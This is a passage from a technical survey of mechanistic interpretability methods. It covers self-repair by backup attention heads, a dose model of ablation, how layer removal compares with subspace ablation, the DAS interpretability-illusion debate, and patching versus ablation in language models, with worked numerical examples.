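The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, the task of choosing the right one of two names. Three heads, called name movers, normally copy the right name to the output, and earlier work had found eight more that take over when these are missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers and measured the margin, the right name's logit minus the other name's. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' reaction had offset most of the damage.

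A backup head that contributes nothing in the intact model can look identical to an irrelevant head in any test that leaves the name movers in place. Gong and colleagues therefore score each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grows when the name movers are removed. Given one documented backup and one other head, this score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth, damage caused and change in output, the figure fell to 40%, so the reaction depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the removal disturbs the model.

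The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the score agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the score to select heads to complete circuits of induction heads, which continue repeated text. The selected heads did better than random heads in all eight, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

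### Turning an ablation into a dose

An ablation compares two states, intact and removed, so it can't show whether a later component switched on or had been responding in proportion all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) addressed this by varying the amount of signal between those two states. Ahmad also led the earlier study of singular directions in GPT-2 Small.

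In one study, four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, a "core" of one or two MLP neurons separated true statements from false ones. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the partner statement removed 53–57% of the model's margin for the right answer.

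The dose measures how much of the core's signal remains. If a is a neuron's value on the current statement, m is the midpoint between a and its value on the partner, and v is the value that researchers set, then

dose = (v − m)/(a − m)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of its values on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement. If a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner, the midpoint is 2, so setting it to 3.5 on the true statement is a dose of 0.5.

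Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 later directions responded. They had selected these from the weights alone, because each direction promotes or suppresses words such as "true" and "wrong". A direction's contribution E is how much the margin falls when its value is replaced by its value on the partner statement, with the core held at the chosen dose in one run and at the mirror-image dose in the other. Within the range from −1 to +1, they propose the law

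E = own + γ × dose

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes using information from elsewhere in the network, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A direction with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay. For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 at dose 0 and +4 at dose −1. It changes from opposing the right answer to supporting it, although its weights and its rule for responding stay the same.

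Of the 81 directions, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. A nonzero γ shows that a direction's contribution depends on the core, but not that the dependence is linear. To test linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the law at doses +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The median error was within 9% of each direction's range, and the predictions explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. Another smooth curve might fit these results as well, but a component that stays inactive and then suddenly switches on would not.

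Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is an opposition already present in the intact model, which the ablation releases. The weights provide some support for this. The more closely a later direction's input weights align with what the core writes, the larger its γ tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, the alignment doesn't predict the sign of γ, and it predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the size of γ. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small's name-choosing circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

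This also suggests another way to read Gong and colleagues' results. A component with own = 3 and γ = −3 contributes nothing in the intact model and +3 at dose 0, so it would look like a dormant backup in a test of only those two states. The backups' response grew as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers. That fits a proportional response, but several backups that switch on at different points could produce the same pattern.

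The evidence for the law comes mainly from one task with two possible answers, read at a single token, and responses level off beyond a dose of −1. Counterweights may have been the large majority because of how Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions. They also accept that a component with almost no connection to the core in the intact model could activate only after an ablation, which would make it a true backup. The law doesn't rule out other mechanisms, such as rescaling. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for heads, but exchanging one value for another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector the way deleting a head does.

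### What zero and mean ablation do to a single direction

On this account, an ordinary ablation also gives a dose, but its size depends on the data. The table shows the law applied to the neuron and the counterweight from the examples above.

| Core neuron set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement | Counterweight's contribution, true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own value | +1 | +1 | −2 and −2 |
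| The average, 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 and +1 |
| Zero | −0.67 | +0.67 | +3 and −1 |
| Its partner's value | −1 | −1 | +4 and +4 |

If a researcher zeroed the neuron and tested only true statements, the counterweight's contribution would rise by 5. It would rise by 1 with only false statements, and by 3 for either kind with mean ablation. Both ablations delete the same information, but zero is closer than the mean to the neuron's value on the false statement. Zeroing therefore also pushes the model towards answering "false" on both statements, which makes it less accurate on the true one and more accurate on the false one.

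The contributions in the table apply when the partner statement receives the mirror-image dose, as in the experiment. An ordinary ablation sets the neuron to the same constant on both statements. The paper's measure would then give +1 for either constant, because it cancels any push that the two statements share. Researchers would have to look at the answers themselves to detect a shared push.

Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference set is balanced, but the dose varies between pairs. If the neuron is 2.6 on a true statement and 2.2 on its partner, the same average of 2 gives the true statement a dose of −2. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, such doses reached a magnitude of 5.1, far outside the range where they tested the law. When resampled values come from the same task, about half leave the signal nearly intact and half reverse it. Some of the noise in earlier studies of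 self-repair may therefore be variation in the dose.

### A head and the MLP in its own layer

The network's response can begin inside the ablated layer, because the MLP reads a stream that already contains the attention output. Suppose the stream is the single number 1, a head adds 2, and the MLP then adds the square of what it receives. The MLP adds 9 when the head is present and 1 when it is removed.

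| Removed | Stream after the layer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 + 9 = 12 | – |
| The head | 1 + 1 = 2 | −10 |
| The MLP | 3 | −9 |
| Both | 1 | −11 |

The separate effects sum to −19, but removing both parts changes the stream by −11. The head itself wrote 2, and the other 8 units of its effect came from the MLP.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives this reaction exactly. Let r be the stream after attention, η the part of the head's write that the ablation removes, and g the combined effect of normalisation and the MLP. The MLP's output changes by

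g(r − η) − g(r) = −Dg(r)η − R

Here Dg(r) is the derivative of g, which describes how the MLP's write responds to small changes in its input. The remainder R has size at most Λ‖η‖², where Λ bounds the curvature of g, so halving the removed part cuts this bound to a quarter. In the example, the derivative at 3 is 6, so the first term is −12. The remainder is +4, which gives the correct total of −8.

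If researchers also project some directions out of the MLP's output, the projection removes those directions from this reaction too. Removing the MLP's entire output removes the whole reaction. If they ablate only the MLP, the reaction is zero because the MLP's input has not changed.

Khemais tested how much such reactions matter in five small four-layer transformers. The networks saw pairs of symbols and had to recall the value paired with a given key. A marker indicated whether the prompt showed the key itself or a substitute for it. Khemais removed low-rank subspaces from the weights of important heads and MLPs in 39 combinations, then compared the edited networks with a prediction that ignored reactions between parts. The larger the measured interaction, the less often that prediction matched the network's answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A threshold that seemed to clearly separate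 good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed on the full set of 39. A smaller network trained on a different recall task gave a similar correlation of −0.90.

Adding up the effects of separate edits can be misleading. In one network, editing one head caused a particular wrong answer on 93% of prompts with the first marker, while the network still answered 96% of the other prompts correctly. Editing the same layer's MLP as well restored correct answers on prompts with the first marker but made the network fail on 98% of the others. The interaction between the two edits could contribute to this reversal, but Khemais's measurements also show that the second edit removed a large signal common to both kinds of prompt, which alone could have reversed the errors.

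Reactions across layers are harder to predict. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) could not find a simple rule for whether a cross-layer interaction would add to the damage or reduce it. Khemais split the interaction into a part that arises when each layer is edited alone and a part that appears only when several are edited together. Over the 18 combinations that spanned several layers, the two parts had medians of 0.31 and 0.59 logits, but their total had a median of only 0.30 because they often partly cancelled. Khemais also zeroed three pairs of heads and MLPs from different layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The effect of removing both members of a pair differed from the sum of their separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of the separate effects' combined size.

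### Reactions to a missing layer and to missing directions

Skipping a whole layer removes both its attention and its MLP, so only later layers and the final rescaling can respond. Removing a few directions from what an attention head writes to the residual stream leaves that layer's MLP in place, so it can respond first. If researchers instead ablate the directions from the stream after the layer has finished, only later parts of the network can respond.

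*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to write partly against the layer before it. The cosine between neighbouring writes averaged about −0.2, more than ten times the typical overlap between unrelated directions. In the nearest thing to a dose experiment on whole layers, Patrawala and colleagues then multiplied one layer's write by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it. The opposition grew almost in proportion to the factor. When they removed the write entirely, the cosine often became positive, meaning that the next layer wrote partly in the missing layer's direction. They caution that full removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate repair mechanism may explain the change of sign.

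The opposition is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer's response by a linear map and examined the 50 strongest directions in the previous layer's write. The next layer cancelled nearly the whole write along many of these directions, with a coefficient near −1, and reinforced it along others, with a coefficient near +0.5. Removing one unit of the write along a cancelled direction also removes the cancellation, so there is almost no net change. Removing one unit along a reinforced direction takes about 1.5 units out of the stream, because the reinforcement is lost too. A subspace ablation may remove mostly one kind of direction, so it can make a direction look either irrelevant or unusually important. Removing the whole layer affects both kinds at once. This mechanism can't account for all self-repair, because it is absent from GPT-2, where Gong and colleagues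 studied backup heads.

These results resemble the dose law, but the law does not apply directly to whole layers. With a single neuron and two classes, everything downstream receives the same dose. A layer writes in thousands of directions, and each later component reads its own combination of them, so the same removal is a different dose for each component. Ahmad and colleagues derive a version of the law for this case, but it assumes that responses stay linear, and zeroing a whole layer could easily push many of them out of the linear range. Even with two core neurons, changing both at low doses produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to changing each alone.

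Whole-layer repair also depends on the network and the layer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines models that make predictions from tables of data. When a layer is skipped, their performance typically drops and then recovers over the following layers, but in one family, TabPFN(2.5), it usually does not recover after an early layer is skipped. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block from an image model with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content rather than just the size of the disturbance, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small depended on which heads were missing.

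Researchers can measure how the rest of the network responds to either kind of removal by repeating the ablation with every later write, and the final rescaling factor, held at its value from the intact network. The difference between this run and the ordinary ablation is the combined response of everything downstream. Lad and colleagues' layer deletions left 72–95% of top predictions unchanged, but without such a run we can't tell how many survived because the layer contributed little and how many because later layers compensated. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiment, removing one or two directions reduced logic accuracy to chance, so any repair was too weak to restore the answer.

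## What removing a layer can and cannot show about a subspace

Removing a layer and ablating a subspace of the residual stream just after it both delete what the layer writes into the subspace. Removing the layer also deletes what it writes outside the subspace, while ablation also deletes what was already in the subspace before the layer. These additional deletions can raise or lower an answer's score by any amount, so the result of one removal would not limit the result of the other even if later layers responded linearly. In real networks, self-repair and unfamiliar inputs to later layers make it even harder to infer one result from the other.

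### Four pairs of results

In the table, a removal is "harmful" if it lowers task accuracy clearly more than a matched random control does. The subspace ablation applies to the residual stream just after the layer.

| Layer removal | Subspace ablation | What the pair supports | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | The task needs something the layer does and something in the subspace | Earlier layers filled the subspace, and the layer matters for another reason |
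| Harmful | Harmless | The layer does something for the task outside the subspace | The subspace holds one of two copies, or later layers repaired the smaller loss |
| Harmless | Harmful | Later layers use the subspace but can do without the layer's write | Effects inside the layer cancel, or later layers repaired the loss of the layer |
| Harmless | Harmless | The task needs neither of them while everything else is intact | Backups exist for both, or the test is too easy to show the damage |

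The result of removing a layer is also less informative when that result is common. Removing the first layer ruins almost everything a model does, so it would be harmful whichever subspace a researcher was studying. Models can usually do without any single middle layer, so a harmless removal there is unsurprising whether or not the subspace matters. Kean and Boix-Adsera's rank-2 ablation at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B reduced logic accuracy to chance, and this result would be just as convincing if skipping layer 22 turned out to have no effect.

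If removing the layer and ablating the subspace both hurt performance, ablating only what the layer writes to the subspace tests whether the two results are connected. If this narrower ablation does no damage, the layer probably matters for something it writes outside the subspace.

### Two effects that cancel

Suppose the right answer leads by 1 point when the residual stream enters a layer. The layer then adds 2 points to this lead through a direction u and subtracts 2 through a direction v.

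| Removed | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 |
| The write along u | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| The write along v | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| The whole layer | 1 |

Removing the layer changes nothing, while removing one direction from its write reverses the answer.

Cancellation this exact on every prompt is probably rare. A layer might instead contribute +3 and −1 on half the prompts and +1 and −3 on the others. Removing it would then lower the lead by 2 points on the first half and raise it by 2 on the second, so the average change would be zero even though every prompt was affected. Researchers can detect this by checking the change on each prompt.

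### A layer that matters and a subspace that does not

Suppose the right answer is 1 point behind when the stream enters the layer, and the layer adds 3 points through a direction a. The layer also writes along a direction b, which perfectly indicates the right answer but is not read by any later layer. A probe might well find b. Removing the layer leaves the answer 1 point behind, while ablating b leaves it 2 points ahead, as in the intact model. The ablation correctly shows that b doesn't affect the answer, but it provides no evidence about a.

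Redundancy can produce the same pair of results. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the intact model, and the layer adds 3 points to that lead through a and another 3 through b, ablating either direction leaves a lead of 2, while ablating both, or removing the layer, puts the right answer behind. In this case the model does use b. Ablating a alone distinguishes the two cases, since it reverses the answer only if b is unused. But the researcher has to know about a to run this test, and the refit check can show whether there is another copy to look for.

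### A subspace that only passes through

If a layer writes nothing into a subspace, skipping it leaves that part of the stream intact, however much later layers depend on it.

A layer's MLP can be dispensable even when a direction in the residual stream at the same depth is essential. In GPT-2 Small, on the indirect-object task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal at the last token that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that carries the signal. Patching this direction from a prompt with the names in the opposite order made the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. When they instead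 patched all the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP, the model never switched, because the signal bypasses this MLP through the residual stream.

### A direction with more effect than its whole MLP

Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS inside that MLP, on the 3,072 hidden activations just before its output matrix. DAS found a direction that had a substantial effect when patched, although patching all 3,072 activations had almost none. They call this an interpretability illusion because the direction appears to carry the name-order signal in a component that the model does not use for it.

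The illusion needs two ingredients. One is a disconnected direction, which differs between the two prompts but which the output matrix maps to zero. The other is a dormant direction, which could change the answer but has nearly the same value on both prompts. Patching either one alone does nothing. Patching along their sum does have an effect, as a network with one input and three hidden values shows:

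1. The network turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it simply returns x. The first hidden value is disconnected and the second is dormant.
2. The inputs 1 and 5 give (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions, scaled to length one.
3. The dot products of the hidden values with v are 1/√2 and 5/√2. They differ only because of the disconnected value.
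4. Patching from 5 into 1 adds the difference, 4/√2, times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1).
5. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the network had received the other input.

The third hidden value, which normally carries the input to the output, hasn't changed. If we instead patch the first two values together, we get (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. The edit along v works by changing the second value to 2, although that value is 0 for every real input.

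In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space are disconnected from it. The remaining dimensions, at most 768, form the output matrix's row space, the part of the input that affects the output. The table compares patches in the MLP and in the residual stream. "Margin lost" is the average drop in the right name's logit lead over the wrong name, as a percentage of the original lead. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

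| Patched | Margin lost | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that three key later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the stream direction keeps most of its effect in the corresponding test. The problem remains in a search for a 100-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction. The MLP subspace found this way reduces the margin by 62%, although the whole MLP still has almost no effect.

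Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on an MLP with random weights. They patched this MLP and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the one in the trained MLP. Such a direction can therefore exist because of where an MLP sits in the network, even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task.

Cancellation is another possible reading. In the small network, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contribute +x and −x to the output, which are the +2 and −2 of the earlier example when x = 2. We can't determine from the algebra whether the first two hidden values are irrelevant or contain two meaningful signals that cancel.

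Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but think cancellation is less likely in GPT-2. By their argument, almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream will contain such a direction, so it would be surprising if all of them held strong signals that cancelled almost perfectly. The random-weight experiment supports this view, though it cannot rule out real cancellation in a particular trained MLP.

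### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that information often lies partly in directions that the next matrix maps to zero, and that this is just a fact about the network's geometry. In their view, the small network computes x − x + x, and both ways of tracing the input to the output are legitimate.

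They also argue that the row-space test can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the small network, the third hidden value carries the input. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the row-space part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the row-space part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on leaving the shortened vector at a length of 0.45, which weakens the patch. If we rescale it to length one, as an orthogonal projection requires, the output is 5 and the accepted direction passes. But the illusory direction passes too. The network has only one output, so its row space is one-dimensional, and the row-space part of every direction that affects the output lies along the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, with or without rescaling. GPT-2's output matrix has a 768-dimensional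 row space, so the test can be more informative there.

Wu and colleagues' stronger objection concerns the size of the effect in GPT-2, where the MLP direction reduced the margin by 46.7% but switched only 4.2% of the answers. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and note that a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would also halve the margin. The real change was larger than in that example, because the original margin averaged about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and losing 46.7% of it would leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads share the name-order signal, so a single component can matter without switching many answers.

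The reply also criticises a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction fitted to one pair may just insert the other fact's answer, and would probably fail on new facts. This objection does not apply to the name experiment, which used new names, places and sentence templates for testing.

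Both groups agree on where GPT-2 stores the name-order signal. Wu and colleagues traced it through layer 8 by fitting a DAS direction at each point. Patching gave the expected answer 11% of the time at the layer's input, 48% at the attention output and 69% after the layer, but never at the MLP's output. The groups therefore mainly disagree about what the direction inside the MLP means.

### Checks on a learned direction

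Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which every update to a token must pass through, and checking more than the final answer. They confirmed that the expected earlier heads write to the direction DAS found in the stream. They also calculated which direction would most change the later heads' attention. Its cosine with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

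A subspace patch can have a larger effect than patching the whole component without being an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the validated stream direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream. The size of the edit isn't enough to identify an illusion either, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations. In the small network, the patch moved the hidden values by 2.8, less than the distance of 5.7 between the real inputs, but still produced a combination of values that no input gives.

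Another safeguard is to look for subspaces that vary almost independently, so that swapping the contents of one is less likely to produce an unnatural combination. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) applies this approach to the residual stream, without selecting subspaces for their effect when patched.

### The same problem in ablation

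Ablating a direction can create the same illusion, since it also replaces the component along that direction, but with a constant instead of a value from another prompt. Suppose the small network receives 1 and 5 equally often, so its average hidden values are (3, 0, 3).

| Removed | Output for 1 | Output for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5 |
| Illusory direction, set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Illusory direction, set to its average | 3 | 3 |
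| First two hidden values, set to zero | 1 | 5 |

Both ablations of the illusory direction destroy all the information in the output, even though the network works perfectly without the two hidden values that make up the direction. Mean ablation often avoids misleading results, but it doesn't here. A researcher who ablated only this direction would think the network depended on it completely.

Removing the direction from the input side of an MLP's output matrix has the same effect. Projecting a direction out of the matrix's output avoids this problem, because the matrix has already discarded everything in its disconnected dimensions. Part of what remains could still have no effect on later layers, so a similar problem could arise in the residual stream. But Makelov and colleagues found no directions in the stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that leave every later component unaffected.

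The recommended checks also apply to ablation. Researchers can ablate a direction with and without its disconnected part, ablate the whole component, and identify which components write to the direction and which read from it. If ablating the direction is harmful but ablating the whole component is not, they should look for cancellation or a dormant pathway before concluding that the model uses the direction.

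### A contrast and a level

Patching and ablation can disagree even without any illusion. Khemais proves that, in a simplified linear model, patching a component measures the difference between two inputs, while ablating it measures its absolute level on one of them. Let a component contribute an amount α(x) along a fixed direction, and let β be the effect of one unit on the model's score. For an input B and a donor input A, the score on B changes by:

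- Patching: β[α(A) − α(B)]
- Ablation to zero: −βα(B)

Suppose that the model answers "yes" if its score is positive and "no" if it is negative, and that the score is the sum of two components. Each contributes +1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so the scores are 2 and −1, and both answers are correct. Intervening on input B gives:

| Intervention | Score on B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | No |
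| Patch one component from A | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Set one component to zero | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | No |
| Set one component to its average | 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 | No |
| Set both components to zero | 0 | Undecided |

Patching either component alone changes the answer, but ablating either one alone does not. If one layer wrote both components as directions, removing that layer would erase the distinction between the inputs, even though removing either direction alone would leave both answers correct.

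Conversely, zeroing a component can have an effect when patching it has none. If a component contributes +3 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, while setting it to zero lowers both scores by 3. Mean ablation also changes nothing here, because it measures distance from the average rather than from zero.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained on the recall task described earlier. Prompts in this task show either the key or a substitute for it. Patching the first layer's MLP between the two kinds of prompt changed 85% of the answers. After a low-rank ablation of the same MLP's weights, the network still answered 57% of prompts of the affected kind correctly. In nearly all the other cases, it treated the displayed symbol as the key itself. The ablation reduced accuracy, but it made the MLP look less important than patching had. The theorem's exact formulas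 also assume that other components do not react, so self-repair in a real language model can add to the disagreement.

Intervening on one component at a time also misses effects that depend on combinations of components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single-site patching misses when the output is a cubic function of several sites' values and the connections between the sites are affine (linear plus a constant). Single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the possible dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. These shares match the proportion of terms that multiply values from different sites (3 of 10 and 40 of 56).

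Testing components jointly as well as separately is worth the extra runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including patching that restores a behaviour, ablation that destroys it, and replication of both effects on new examples.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have often tried to confirm where a model stores a fact by editing the weights at that location. But making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by editing a layer is not enough to show that the layer stored the tower's location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact does not tell researchers which layer is best to edit. They also point out that a successful edit does not show that its location was necessary, or that editing elsewhere would have worked less well.

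Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on the same dormant pathways. They studied ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely reproduced ROME's edits by changing the MLP's hidden activations along one direction by an adjustable amount. They scored each intervention by how far it raised the new answer's probability towards 100%, where 1 is complete success. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score was below 0.001.

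An edit can therefore connect a signal that identifies the Eiffel Tower, but normally has no effect, to the output "Rome". This works whether or not the layer had any role in recalling "Paris". That may not matter to someone who only wants to change the answer, but it does if they treat the successful edit as evidence about the original computation.

Removing a layer tests whether the model needs it to give the old answer, while an edit tests whether changing the layer can produce a new one. An edit could easily succeed in a layer that the model doesn't need for the old answer.

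### When layer removal misses a difference

Layer removal may provide little detail, as a study of grammar shows. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared simpler and more complex English sentences in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each kind of sentence, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at every layer, which is the number of independent ways the activations vary. Because activations can lie on a curved surface, this number can be smaller than the rank of any linear subspace that contains them. They also skipped each layer in turn and recorded how often the model still predicted the same next token.

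| Simpler and more complex sentences | Intrinsic dimension | Layer removal |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses joined by "and", or nested with "that" | Higher for nested clauses, from the middle layers onwards | Usually more harmful for nested clauses |
| "The nurses thanked the cooks that were leaving", or "The cooks that the nurses thanked were leaving" | Higher for the second type, mostly in earlier layers | No clear difference |
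| A description that fits only one of two people, or either of them | Slightly higher when it fits either | No clear difference |

Layer removal thus distinguished only one of the three pairs, and the results for that pair varied by model. In four of the six models, removing layers around the middle, where intrinsic dimension peaks on ordinary text, caused a clear dip in matching predictions for nested clauses. In Qwen, the dip came from removing layers just after those, and in Gemma it was larger for the clauses joined by "and".

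The null results for the other two pairs don't show that the models process the sentences identically. Skipping a layer removes everything it writes, so general damage to both kinds of sentence could hide a small difference between them. The difference may also not affect the next token. A model could represent who was leaving differently in the two sentences and still predict a full stop after both. Asking the model who was leaving would be a more sensitive test.

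The intrinsic-dimension result also does not show that the models use the extra dimensions. It describes how the activations vary, and like a probe, it can detect differences that have no effect on the output. Baroni and colleagues describe their layer removals as a proof of concept and say that the mechanism still needs explaining. Researchers would have to find directions that separate the two kinds of sentence and ablate them during a task whose answer depends on the grammar to test whether a particular subspace is responsible.
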